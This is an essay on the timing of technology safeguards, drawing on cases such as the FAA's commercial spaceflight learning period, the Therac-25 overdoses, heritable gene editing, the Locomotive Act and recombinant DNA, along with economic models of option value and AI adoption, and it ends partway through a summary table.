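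The lead time for secure routing was clearly longer than the warning gap, but it is hard to say whether the early designers should have built it in. Researchers first published practical public-key encryption in the late 1970s, when computers were so slow that using it for every routing message would have taken a lot of computing time. By the late 1990s, slow computers were a much weaker reason to leave out secure routing, but each year of growth added more networks that had to be persuaded to adopt it.

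### Whether late fixes cost more

Many engineers believe that the cost of fixing a mistake rises steeply the longer they leave it. If they are right, waiting is expensive even when it is safe. Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues (2004), in *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle*, estimated the increase for NASA. If correcting a mistake in a project's requirements cost 1 unit while engineers were still writing them, they estimated that it would cost 3 to 8 units during design, 7 to 16 during construction, 21 to 78 during testing, and 29 to more than 1,500 once the system was in operation.

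In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) studied 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and did not find that defects were harder to fix when they were left longer. Developers had logged their working time in minutes and the phases in which they introduced and removed each defect. The researchers divided the time spent on each round of checking by the number of defects it removed.

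A typical mistake in the requirements took 13 minutes to fix in the first review and 24 minutes in testing of the whole system. For a typical coding mistake, the time rose from 10 minutes to 13. Almost none of the increases were statistically significant, and the largest significant one, for mistakes made in planning, was threefold. The time taken by the slowest tenth of fixes did not rise sharply either.

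The two groups disagree partly because they studied different kinds of projects. NASA's figures are for systems like a spacecraft or a military aircraft, where a changed requirement can mean rebuilding hardware. The typical project in the software study lasted two months, had six people and produced about 4,200 lines of code. All 171 teams also used a method that makes developers look for mistakes early, and two of the study's authors worked for the institute that promotes it.

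The software study also stops at delivery, so it cannot test NASA's largest figure, which is for systems already in operation. It measures working time and leaves out the damage a defect does before anyone fixes it.

But the studies do overlap in the testing phase, where their results differ by a factor of ten or more. NASA's evidence is weaker than its precise numbers make it seem. One of its three methods was estimating the costs of a hypothetical project. Menzies and colleagues traced nine sources that the NASA paper had listed as studies of the subject, and found that only one used data from real projects and several were made-up examples.

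The steep rise is therefore not a general law, and waiting does not necessarily make a safeguard a hundred times more expensive. It may even make it cheaper, if people learn something useful in the meantime. The cost seems to depend mostly on how much other people have built on top of the mistake. The AEC could lower a reactor's power limit years after the reactor was built, but a utility could not sensibly replace a containment building with a larger one. Menzies and colleagues accept a similar distinction, suggesting that mistakes in an aircraft carrier's basic design may still be too expensive to change late, even if programmers can keep revising the software for its lifts and radar displays.

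## Whether anyone acted when the agreed moment came

Even when engineers can build a safeguard in time, someone has to require it. People who put safeguards off often say when the waiting should end, but in these three cases it did not end as planned. The US Congress set a date after which officials could write passenger-safety rules for commercial spacecraft. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a draft policy on medical software that it was supposed to finish. An international group of scientists set conditions that researchers should meet before anyone edited the genes of future children.

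### The spaceflight learning period

In 2004 Congress gave the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) the power to regulate the safety of people aboard commercial spacecraft, but barred it from using most of that power for eight years. The rules would then draw on the experience companies gained during this "learning period". Companies had to warn passengers of the risks in writing. The FAA could still protect people on the ground, and it could restrict any design or practice that had killed or seriously injured someone on board, or nearly had.

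Congress has since moved the end date from December 2012 to October 2015, then to October 2023, and then in short steps to January 2025. The date is now 1 January 2028, so a pause originally set at eight years will last at least 23. Some of these extensions were small parts of much larger laws. SpaceRef's *FAA Extends Safety Regulations “Learning Period” for Commercial Human Spaceflight* (2023) reported that one was in the stopgap bill that kept the federal government from shutting down that October. SpaceNews reported that the latest was in the annual defence bill.

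The industry argues that there have been too few flights to learn from, and SpaceNews gives the same reason for the early extensions. Space tourism developed much more slowly than its promoters expected in 2004. Blue Origin flew its first paying customer in 2021 and Virgin Galactic in 2023. The vehicles also have little in common. Virgin Galactic drops a rocket plane from a larger aircraft, Blue Origin launches a capsule on a booster for a few minutes in space, and SpaceX sends people into orbit for days. A detailed rule based on one of these designs could be useless or harmful for the others.

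In April 2025 an industry committee convened by the FAA concluded that commercial human spaceflight "remains in an early development phase" and had no urgent need for new rules. In *Extend the Learning Period and Preserve Informed Consent*, the Alliance for Space Development asks for the learning period to last at least eight more years.

No tourist or government astronaut has died on a commercial space mission, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations*, updated in November 2026. That record supports the industry's position, but if there have been too few flights to base rules on, the same small number can't show that flying is safe. If every flight had a 2 percent chance of killing someone, companies would still have about a 13 percent chance of completing 100 flights without a death.

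In October 2014 Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke up during a test flight over California, killing one pilot and injuring the other. The co-pilot had unlocked the craft's movable tail too early. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the builder, Scaled Composites, had not protected the craft against that single mistake. The FAA already required companies to analyse the effects of human error, but it had waived part of this requirement for SpaceShipTwo, so the crash cannot clearly be blamed on the learning period. About a year after the crash, Congress extended the learning period by eight years.

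The law that made this extension also required the FAA to identify ways of measuring when the industry would be ready for rules, and to commission an independent review. The FAA produced a list of indicators in 2017, but later acknowledged that they had no "specific and measurable metrics".

The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, published the review, *Assessing the Readiness for Human Commercial Spaceflight Safety Regulations*, in 2023. Ligor, Miller and colleagues found that the industry still had a lot of work to do on its voluntary safety standards, but they recommended that Congress let the learning period expire and that the FAA set up a committee to hear from industry. In September 2023 the FAA told Congress that both it and the companies were ready. Congress extended the period anyway, and the committee that the FAA then set up recommended a new list of indicators.

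Supporters of a longer pause want the companies to finish their voluntary standards first, so that the FAA can build on them. Critics reply that companies will give the standards more attention once the pause ends. The critics have a point, because a company that dislikes regulation has little reason to hurry if finishing the standards would bring the rules closer. The industry committee gave a more innocent explanation for the slow progress, saying that the standards were growing about as fast as the business. In late 2022 the GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, counted only seven companies that had launched people or planned to before 2026.

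Even if Congress lets the period end in 2028, passengers will not have new protections straight away. In 2024 the FAA estimated that, without another extension, final rules would take effect around April 2028, more than three years after the January 2025 end date. A similar delay after January 2028 would push the rules to 2031 or later. The industry also doubts that the FAA has enough staff and money for the job.

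So far the delay has done little harm. Few people fly, they have agreed to the risk in writing, and an accident would be unlikely to hurt anyone else. But the end date has not stopped the waiting, as it was supposed to.

### The FDA's software policy

Between June 1985 and January 1987, Therac-25 radiation-therapy machines gave six patients massive overdoses. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, had installed only eleven of the machines.

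The Therac-25 could treat patients with either electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment required an electron beam about 100 times as strong as the one for electron treatment. The beam hit a metal target to produce X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter weakened and evened out the radiation. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each treatment. If the strong beam came on while the turntable was in the wrong position, nothing would weaken it before it reached the patient.

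Machines of this kind traditionally had hardware interlocks, switches and circuits that physically prevent the beam from firing when equipment is out of place. AECL replaced many of them with software checks, as Leveson explains in *Medical Devices*. The company's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion, without justification.

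In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, and quickly corrected it. The software registered only part of the change and fired an X-ray-strength beam with the turntable set for electrons. The screen showed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, and indicated that the patient had received too little radiation. She pressed the key to continue. The prescribed dose was 180 rads, and later simulations suggested the patient received between 16,500 and 25,000. He died five months later. An AECL engineer reportedly told the hospital that the machine could not overdose a patient. The hospital put it back into service on 7 April, and four days later it gave another patient a fatal overdose.

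An earlier model, the Therac-20, contained the same software error, but it had kept its hardware interlocks and injured nobody. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, use this comparison to argue that engineers must make a whole system safe even when its software fails. AECL had left out hardware interlocks, which the industry already used, because it trusted the computer to do the same job. Its 1987 repairs included a new hardware circuit that stopped the beam after one pulse if the radiation was too strong.

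The FDA's unfinished policy was not to blame for these overdoses. The FDA published its first draft in September 1987, eight months after the last accident. It already had authority over radiation machines, but it had let the Therac-25 onto the market without a close review because it accepted that the machine was "substantially equivalent" to existing ones. A requirement to analyse software failures might have revealed the danger, but the draft mainly covered which computer products the FDA would regulate.

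The FDA revised its draft policy on medical software in 1989. The agency said it would use the least regulation that would reasonably assure safety. For example, it would exempt programs that advised doctors, as long as a competent person had time to check the advice before it affected a patient. The agency never completed the policy and withdrew the draft in 2005. By then, according to the FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2019), medical software had become so common and varied that the draft no longer dealt with all the issues. Lawyers kept using the withdrawn draft to advise their clients because they had little other guidance.

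In the meantime, the FDA still regulated some software. It classified many kinds of program one at a time, and in 1996 it adopted quality rules for medical devices that also covered the design of their software. This makes the effect of the missing policy hard to measure. New York Times reporters found 621 mistakes in radiation treatment in New York State between 2001 and 2008, including some that closely resembled the Therac-25 accidents. In many cases, staff had set up a machine wrongly or overlooked a warning on the screen, and a general software policy might have prevented few of these mistakes.

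#### Whether informal warnings are enough

Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, makes the best case for what the FDA did. In *Agency Threats* (2011), he argues that when an industry is changing quickly and the facts are unclear, regulators can do better with warnings and informal guidance than with binding rules. A warning is quick to issue and easy to change, so it does less damage if the regulator has misunderstood the technology. Wu limits the argument to periods of high uncertainty, and thinks informal methods are much harder to justify once an industry has settled.

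Cortez (2014), in *Regulating Disruptive Innovation*, accepts that informal warnings can be useful for a short time, but uses the FDA's record to show how they can go wrong. Companies get used to the weak early policy, and the regulator finds it hard to change course without a tragedy or other large failure. He contrasts this with the Federal Communications Commission, which also began with informal warnings about the Internet but soon turned them into binding rules.

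Another objection to informal methods is that agencies often use them to get around White House review and other checks on their power (Brito 2014).

Wu's argument is sound for the first few years of a technology, and it doesn't require a regulator to wait for an accident. But someone has to decide that the uncertain period is over. The FDA had no deadline for that decision, and software kept changing, so officials always faced some new product they did not yet understand.

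### Heritable gene editing

Heritable gene editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that a child is born with the change and can pass it on. The CRISPR method, developed from 2012, made such editing far easier. In December 2015 the scientific academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit on gene editing in Washington. Its organising committee concluded that it would be "irresponsible" to use heritable editing in patients until researchers had resolved the relevant safety issues and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. The committee also called for proper regulatory oversight of any use. It said that nobody had yet met these conditions and that scientists and the public should revisit the question regularly.

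The committee did not say what error rate would be safe enough or how anyone would measure consensus. It had no legal power, so it could not appoint anyone to judge whether its conditions had been met or punish a researcher who went ahead. In February 2017 a committee of the US National Academies gave scientists who wanted to proceed a second respectable set of conditions to choose from. It concluded that clinical trials might be permissible under strict criteria, and it called for continuing public participation instead of prior consensus.

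In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Their father had HIV, but doctors already had simple ways to keep a father from infecting his child during fertility treatment. The edits did not exactly match the natural mutation that protects some people, and nobody could be sure the changes were harmless. Chinese investigators later found that his team had forged an ethics review. Several American scientists had known something of his plans, and some had advised him to stop, but there was no obvious international body to report him to.

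A second summit opened in Hong Kong two days after the news came out. Its organisers condemned the experiment but said it was time to define a responsible path towards clinical trials. In March 2019 a group of prominent scientists and ethicists, including two pioneers of CRISPR, instead called for governments to ban heritable editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years, after which each country would decide for itself.

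China acted within about two years. Health ministry rules had prohibited experiments like He Jiankui's since 2003, but the penalties were weak. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. A third edited child had been born by then. An amendment to China's criminal law that took effect in March 2021 made implanting an edited embryo a crime in itself, with a maximum sentence of seven years. China could have passed such a law in 2016, and it might well have deterred him.

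There is still no international body to decide whether the conditions for heritable genome editing have been met. In 2020 a commission set up by scientific academies proposed a permanent expert panel to assess whether the technique was safe enough, and a third summit, held in London in 2023, concluded that heritable editing "remains unacceptable at this time". In May 2025 three organisations representing cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium, which would replace the open-ended conditions with a date.

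In October 2025 Preventive, a start-up in San Francisco, announced that it had raised about $30 million to find out whether embryo editing could be safe. Its founder promised not to go ahead if the research showed that it was not. That is a reasonable promise, but it leaves the company to judge the safety of a technology that its own future depends on.

### Why deferral outlasts its end point

Political interests explain part of the pattern. *Regulation of Emerging Risks* (2016) argues that American agencies wait until they have enough evidence to justify a rule, and that by then the new industry has the political influence to defeat them, much as in Collingridge's dilemma.

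Medical software fits this account fairly well. When the FDA considered new rules for patient-record programs in the 1990s, health care organisations quickly formed a coalition against them, according to *FDA considers a move to regulate hospital patient information software*. One objection was that no known incidents justified the rules. In 2012 two senators tried to delay the FDA's final guidance on medical apps by more than a year, though some industry groups opposed them because they wanted to know which rules would apply to them.

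Spaceflight fits less well, because the industry got its extensions while it was still tiny. A few companies cared a great deal about the end date, and hardly anyone else was following the issue. The companies on the FAA's advisory committee unanimously called the learning period crucial, and future passengers had no comparable group. So an industry may not need to be very large to prolong a deferral.

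Extending an end date is also usually easier than meeting it. Congress could prolong the learning period with a few lines in a bill that it had to pass anyway. Letting the period expire would have meant years of work for the FAA, including a cost-benefit analysis and public comment, and some blame for Congress if the rules turned out badly. If the work is just as hard whenever it begins, and each further year without rules adds only a small risk, postponing by one year will look sensible every year, even if the combined risk over twenty years far outweighs the burden of the work. Whoever set the date can usually move it, as some AI companies have since done with their own safety commitments.

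The same habit can keep a safeguard in place. Since late 2015, a clause in the law that funds the FDA has stopped the agency from considering applications to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Congress has repeatedly renewed the clause, which would otherwise lapse. Temporary arrangements of both kinds tend to survive because renewing them takes less effort than reopening the argument.

A condition is harder to extend openly than a date, but it has little force unless someone has the job of deciding whether it has been met. Nobody had that job for gene editing. For spaceflight, RAND and the FAA both assessed whether the condition had been met, but Congress had kept the decision for itself and did not have to explain why it disagreed. The FAA's indicators had no numbers attached, which made this easier because the industry could always argue that it was not ready.

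Harm has often prompted action where agreed dates and conditions did not. The FDA improved its accident reporting and software guidelines after the Therac-25 overdoses, and China made heritable editing a crime after the births in Shenzhen. The Congressional Research Service notes that a fatal accident in space could push Congress and the FAA into making rules quickly, whether or not they were ready. So putting off safeguards until an agreed moment can mean putting them off until the first serious accident. That is tolerable when the accident is likely to be small and easy to trace to its cause. The Therac-25 met neither condition very well. The hospital in Tyler kept using the machine after the first overdose there because nobody at the hospital understood what had happened.

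## What happened when safeguards came early, and when waiting pays

Early safeguards also have drawbacks, which are easy to overlook because nobody campaigns for a product that a rule kept off the market. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the cost of strangling AI would be "incalculable". It adds that laws against fraud and discrimination already cover many of the likely harms, and that large companies often welcome regulation because, unlike smaller rivals, they can afford it.

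Waiting seems to have some historical support. In an article for CEPA, a policy institute, the consultant Brian Williamson writes that regulators let steam and electricity spread and dealt with particular uses once they proved dangerous, as with railway safety. He also points out that a rule covering only AI can keep a more dangerous human decision-maker in place.

### The Locomotive Act

The usual example of a foolish early rule is the British law that made a man with a red flag walk in front of every motor vehicle. It began as a law for steam traction engines, heavy machines that hauled loads and pulled ploughs. Parliament first regulated them in the *Locomotive Act 1861* because their use was "likely to become common". The Act helped the industry at first. Nicholson (1982), in *The Losing Battle, 1861–81*, finds that steam vehicles multiplied faster once they had legal recognition and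 no longer faced discriminatory tolls.

But the Act also let people who objected to the engines ask the government for a daytime ban in their area. Agnew, who traced these bans through newspapers and parliamentary records, found that they increasingly hampered farm work from 1862. Where a ban applied, a farmer could not drive a ploughing engine by road between fields during the day. The Home Secretary said he had to impose a ban whenever the local chief constable confirmed the complaint.

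After a campaign against the bans, Parliament passed the Locomotive Act of 1865. It lowered the speed limit to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns. Each engine needed three attendants, and one had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag and signal the driver to stop if a horse looked likely to panic. That was fairly sensible when nearly all other traffic depended on horses, and for engine owners it was better than staying off the road all day. Some towns soon obtained new bans anyway, one of which allowed engines to move only between 3 and 8 in the morning.

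The bigger mistake was the definition, which covered any vehicle that ran on steam or "any other than Animal Power" and so also applied to light petrol cars when inventors built them twenty years later. Parliament was slow to fix this. It dropped the flag in England in 1878, but somebody still had to walk 20 yards ahead. Many people believe the flag lasted until 1896, a myth Montgomery tries to correct in *A red flag for one of motoring's most persistent myths*. In 1896 Parliament exempted vehicles under 3 tons and let them travel at up to 14 miles an hour. It kept the old limits for heavy locomotives, and in 1916 Commercial Motor was still reminding their owners of the 4-mile-an-hour limit in *The Law of Locomotives*.

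Writers disagree about how much harm the Act did. The Independent (2015) quotes one who thinks it practically ended innovation in powered road transport for more than 25 years. Traffic in Towns' *The growth of motor traffic* says it held the car back "for a few years" after the first one arrived from Germany in 1888. Autocar describes Britain in 1895 as a decade behind France and Germany, with no car maker and perhaps six cars. Some historians think the Act hardly mattered, and blame British engineering firms for caring more about craftsmanship than about production methods and customers.

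The 25-year estimate cannot be right for petrol cars, since nobody had a practical one before the mid-1880s. It is more plausible for steam, but passenger steam carriages had already failed before the Act. Walter Hancock's carriages carried nearly 3,000 people around London in a month in 1836, but the business had died out by about 1840. The delay for cars was probably less than ten years, and Britain then caught up quickly, with nearly 400,000 motor vehicles by 1914.

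Even so, the Act was a safeguard that did more harm than good, at least once there were cars for it to hold back. Much of that harm arose because Parliament was slow to revise a rule that had once made sense.

Steamboats are a less favorable example for Williamson. The US Congress waited until the danger of their boilers was visible, then passed a weak law in 1838 and an effective one only in 1852. The Patent Office counted more than 2,500 deaths from steamboat boiler explosions by 1848.

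### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria, usually *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. Some worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread cancer. There was no evidence that this would happen, but nobody could rule it out.

In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that gave bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics, or DNA from animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions that depended on how dangerous each experiment seemed.

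The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this into guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of laboratory containment, required weakened bacteria for riskier work and banned a few experiments. NIH scientists then tested the danger directly by putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and feeding the bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. Other biologists discovered that animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot process, which made accidental harm less likely. The NIH relaxed its guidelines at the end of 1978 and several times afterwards, until most experiments needed only ordinary laboratory care.

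James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later regretted it and thought the dangers were imaginary. The rules also hindered research. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard had to go to a British military laboratory to try to clone the human insulin gene, because the work required the strictest containment. The new company Genentech succeeded first by building the gene chemically, which the rules restricted much less. The rules probably hindered research on tumour viruses most.

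Berg continued to defend the precautions. The pause lasted about seven months and covered only a small part of biology. The strictest guidelines lasted two and a half years, and the NIH could loosen them as evidence came in, without asking Congress for a new law. Human insulin made by bacteria was on sale in the United States by 1982, so the industry did not suffer a long setback.

Berg also argued that scientists had won the public's trust by raising the problem themselves. This is harder to establish. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months in 1976, and members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to control the research. None became law, perhaps because the NIH already had rules. But the scientists' warnings had also helped cause the public alarm.

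Watson was right that the danger was much smaller than people feared, but he knew that only after other scientists had tested for it. Given what people knew in 1974, it was reasonable to pause a few experiments briefly while scientists found out. But the organisers of Asilomar concentrated on accidents and left out deliberate misuse, at a time when the Soviet Union was starting a secret weapons programme that used the same techniques.

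### Jet airliners in 1925

LeCun's 2023 comparison with jet airlines in 1925 is partly a claim about what anyone could have known at the time. Earlier that year, 21st Century Chronicle reports, he said that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Engineers later made turbojets extremely reliable.

The first jet airliner, the British de Havilland Comet, is an example that supports him on this point. It entered service in 1952. In early 1954, two Comets broke up in the air, killing 56 people. Investigators put a fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside, as happens on every flight, until the metal cracked. Fatigue had weakened the cabin. British officials had missed this when they approved the aircraft only a few years earlier, so no lawmaker in 1925 could have written a useful rule about it.

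The American aviation industry was asking for regulation in 1925. Untrained pilots were flying worn-out aircraft left over from World War I, and manufacturers and airlines believed that people would not fly and investors would not put in money until the government set standards. Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, said it was the only industry that wanted the government to regulate it. In May 1926 Congress passed the Air Commerce Act, which made Hoover's department responsible for licensing pilots, certifying aircraft, writing traffic rules, maintaining navigation lights and investigating accidents.

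The US Air Commerce Act of 1926 gave officials the power to set rules for existing aircraft and change them later. It contained no rules for jets. In March 1931, an airliner with a wooden wing crashed in Kansas and killed the football coach Knute Rockne. About five weeks later, the Commerce Department grounded aircraft of that model and required inspections of their wings. Flying became much safer over the following decades, although better engines and instruments would have brought much of that improvement without a regulator. Britain had a similar system when its Comet jets broke up in flight in 1954, and it withdrew the aircraft's certificate within days of the second crash.

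LeCun could fairly reply that the 1926 Act dealt with aircraft that were already killing people, while he was objecting to rules against a danger that did not yet exist. The history supports holding off on detailed rules for machines that nobody has designed, but not leaving existing machines unregulated in the meantime. It also suggests that setting up a competent regulator early can help an industry grow, as the 1861 Act briefly did for steam.

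The comparison also assumes that engineers can learn from disasters. Each Comet crash killed everyone on board, but investigators could recover the wreckage and airlines could stop flying the aircraft. Learning from accidents is much less acceptable if one accident could kill a large part of the population, or if nobody could withdraw the technology afterwards.

### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists writing in *Science* gave an early warning about that kind of accident and called on researchers not to create mirror bacteria. Many of the molecules of life can exist in left- and right-handed forms, and all known organisms use the same set. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite set. The scientists feared that immune systems would fail to recognise it and that the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check could not attack it, so it might spread through people,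 animals and plants.

They estimated that nobody could build such an organism for at least a decade. Some of them had been working towards it and stopped. They did not ask for limits on individual mirror-image molecules, which chemists can make without living cells and which may be useful as drugs. One sceptical biologist compared the call to banning the transistor because it might lead to cybercrime thirty years later.

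The restriction disrupts little for now, because no company or hospital depends on mirror bacteria. It would be harder to agree on once researchers had devoted years of their careers to building them. Nobody knows whether the restriction was necessary, and if scientists keep to it, they may never find out, because a catastrophe they prevented would look the same as a false alarm.

### What waiting is worth

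Economists have a precise account of when it is worth keeping a choice open. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set it out in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Henry independently reached a similar result in *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974). Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests.

Suppose planners expect such a road to be worth 60 in the next decade. The forest it would replace will turn out to be worth either 100 or nothing, with equal chances, and planners will know which in ten years. On average the forest is worth 50, so a planner who compares averages will build the road now. A planner who waits will keep the forest if it proves valuable and build the road if it does not. That gives 100 half the time and 60 the other half, or 80 on average. The extra 20 is the option value:

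option value = average of the better choice in each case − the better of the two averages

The planner should wait if going ten years without the road costs less than 20. Option value is never negative, because someone who learns more can still make the same choice as before. It also does not depend on the planner disliking risk.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that this is mathematically the same as the value to a company of postponing an investment. He notes that postponing has value only if people learn something in the meantime and can still change their decision. A government that delays a safeguard while nobody collects evidence gains no option value from the delay.

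Option value can favour either early safeguards or waiting, as can Collingridge's advice to prefer whichever choice is easier to correct. It counts against an early rule that would be hard to repeal, as the Locomotive Act was, but Arrow and Fisher concluded that an efficient policy would generally restrict an activity with irreversible effects. Delaying a safeguard therefore makes most sense when people are learning quickly and could reverse any harm done in the meantime. Later economists found that Arrow and Fisher's result holds less generally when the question is how much to build rather than whether to build.

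### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Economists disagree about how people will learn of AI's dangers. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that the evidence comes with time, however few people use the technology. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new one may have disastrous uses, and some sectors would then be unable to switch back.

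In the paper's main example, there is a 20 percent chance that the technology is of the disastrous kind. If it is, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors using the technology cannot stop using it. The damage in each sector is between one and five times what the new technology produces there. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated risk that the technology is of the disastrous kind, from 20 percent at the start to about 8 percent after 20 years and about 3 percent after 40.

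The best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and then faster. If the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year and the old one by 2 percent, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8 percent a year, it should take almost 60. By the paper's formula, the faster-improving technology should get its first users sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18, but take longer to reach the most dangerous sectors, because the damage grows with the technology's abilities and a short delay sacrifices little of the benefit when most of it lies far in the future.

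In sectors where the damage would be smaller than what the technology produces, the result reverses, and faster improvement justifies wider adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that the dates also depend on parameters nobody has measured for AI. A more reliable conclusion is that companies will adopt the technology too quickly if they bear only part of the damage. One remedy in the paper is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

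Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replies that people may discover some harms only by using AI. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, with a 40 percent chance that it is harmful and also does damage of 30 in each. The first period then has an expected loss of 2, because the expected damage is 12. But widespread use reveals whether AI is harmful, and people continue using it only if it is not. The second period therefore has a 60 percent chance of bringing another 10, which is worth 6 on average, so adopting AI at once has an expected gain of 4.

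This works only if people can stop. If they cannot, each period has an expected loss of 2, and adopting AI everywhere at once is a mistake. Gans finds that when adoption is irreversible, someone who expects AI to do more good than harm should start more slowly than they otherwise would. Someone who expects more harm than good may still want to allow a little use to find out whether they are right.

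People learn about a technology's harms both by testing it in the laboratory and by using it. Laboratory tests work well for drugs and building materials. They are less informative about whether students will stop trying once AI can write their essays, because that depends on how millions of people adapt. Gans is mainly concerned with harms like this one, and with lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks. Learning by use is a bad way to find out how dangerous mirror bacteria are, because the first clear evidence might be a catastrophe.

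In a later paper, Gans finds that making companies pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them in advance. That too depends on the size of the harm, since a company cannot pay more than it owns.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) puts both kinds of learning into one model, where the company knows at least as much as the regulator and may care less about the harm. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the best protection against the worst case is a cap on how far the technology can spread in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. Among policies with this guarantee, it is the only one the regulator would never have a reason to abandon later. A cap leaves companies free to go more slowly if they learn something worrying. But the model assumes that regulators can measure a technology's scale and enforce the limit, which may be difficult for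 software that anyone can copy. The Locomotive Act limited vehicle speeds, and much of the trouble with it was that Parliament so rarely adjusted the limit.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a safeguard costs $10 million. If a government builds it now, there is a 40 percent chance that the technology will develop in an unexpected way and the government will have to rebuild the safeguard for another $10 million. Acting now therefore costs $14 million on average. If the government waits until it understands the technology, it builds the safeguard only once. But there is some chance, *p*, that the danger arrives first, and being unprepared costs $200 million. Waiting therefore costs 10 + 200*p* million dollars on average.

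Waiting saves $4 million on average, which is the value of what the government learns. It is the worse choice once 200*p* is more than 4, or when *p* is above 2 percent. The answer changes a lot under other assumptions:

| Assumption | Cost of acting now ($ million) | Cost of waiting ($ million) | Waiting is worse if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 14 | 10 + 200*p* | 2% |
| There is a 50% chance that nobody will ever need the safeguard | 12 | 5 + 200*p* | 3.5% |
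| The early safeguard prevents only half of the loss | 14 + 100*p* | 10 + 200*p* | 4% |
| The early safeguard also blocks benefits worth 20 | 34 | 10 + 200*p* | 12% |
| Being unprepared costs only 20 | 14 | 10 + 20*p* | 20% |
| The early safeguard blocks benefits worth 20 and prevents only half of the loss | 34 + 100*p* | 10 + 200*p* | 24% |

The risk of having to rebuild, which people often give as a reason to wait, matters fairly little here. Even if the government were certain to rebuild the safeguard, waiting would be worse once *p* exceeded 5 percent. Blocked benefits matter much more. For cars, the Locomotive Act resembled the last row because it held back a valuable product and prevented little harm. The precautions on recombinant DNA were a small burden by comparison, and the scientists feared an epidemic, so even a very small chance of one could justify them.

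The same arithmetic can justify almost anything if the imagined disaster is large enough. If being unprepared costs $200 billion, acting now is better even when *p* is one in 10,000. Few people can tell a chance of one in 10,000 from one in a million, so in such cases the decision depends on whether anyone can plausibly explain how the disaster would happen, and on how much the safeguard blocks in the meantime.

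The government can also change *p*, the chance that the warning gap will be too short for it to decide on and build the safeguard. Suppose *p* is 5 percent, and waiting therefore costs $20 million on average. If $1 million of design work now would let the government build the safeguard much faster and reduce *p* to 1 percent, the total would be $13 million (1 + 10 + 2). That is cheaper than building the safeguard now or waiting without doing the design work.

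## Counting the cases

The historical cases only partly show how often waiting goes wrong. In five of them, someone influential clearly made the "too early" argument. One of the five led to serious harm that better timing would probably have prevented, two have led to none so far, and two are too unclear to judge.

### Which cases meet the rule

A case counts here if someone with a say in the decision or recognised expertise in the technology argued publicly that safeguards should wait until a later stage, and did so before that stage arrived. Enough must also have happened since to test the argument, even if people still dispute whether the stage has arrived.

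The five cases are secrecy about fission in 1939, international control of the atomic bomb, supervised driving systems, autonomous weapons and passenger spaceflight. The first two fit loosely, because Joliot rejected the secrecy scheme in private and Byrnes spoke at a closed meeting. They still count because historians can now read both men's arguments.

In seven other cases, safeguards were delayed for other reasons. Officials thought large nuclear reactors were already safe, not that the danger was far off. Faulty medical software had killed patients before the FDA drafted its policy. The organisers of the 2015 gene-editing summit wanted to postpone using the technology, not the safeguards. With mammal cloning, fusion power, self-replicating nanomachines and Internet routing, few people were pressing for binding safeguards early on, so few had reason to argue against them.

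The other cases are useful only for comparison. People acted early on steam locomotives, embryo research, recombinant DNA, quantum-safe encryption and mirror bacteria. Steamboat boilers were already exploding while Congress waited. Nobody was proposing rules for jet airliners in 1925.

### How the cases came out

In the table, "arrival" compares when the stage arrived with forecasts from the time. A boundary is clear if people could agree on when the stage had arrived. Safeguards were ready if they were in force before serious harm of the kind people feared, and late if the harm came first or if the stage has arrived and they are still missing. The last column is "yes" only if an earlier safeguard would probably have prevented serious harm. A question mark means a reasonable person could choose the opposite answer. The first five rows meet the rule.

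| Case | Arrival | Boundary | Safeguards | Harm traceable to the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy about fission | Sooner | Clear | Ready? | No |
| International control of the atomic bomb | Sooner | Clear | Late | Unclear |
| Supervised driving systems | Later? | Blurred | Late | Yes |
| Autonomous weapons | No dated forecast | Blurred | Late? | Unclear |
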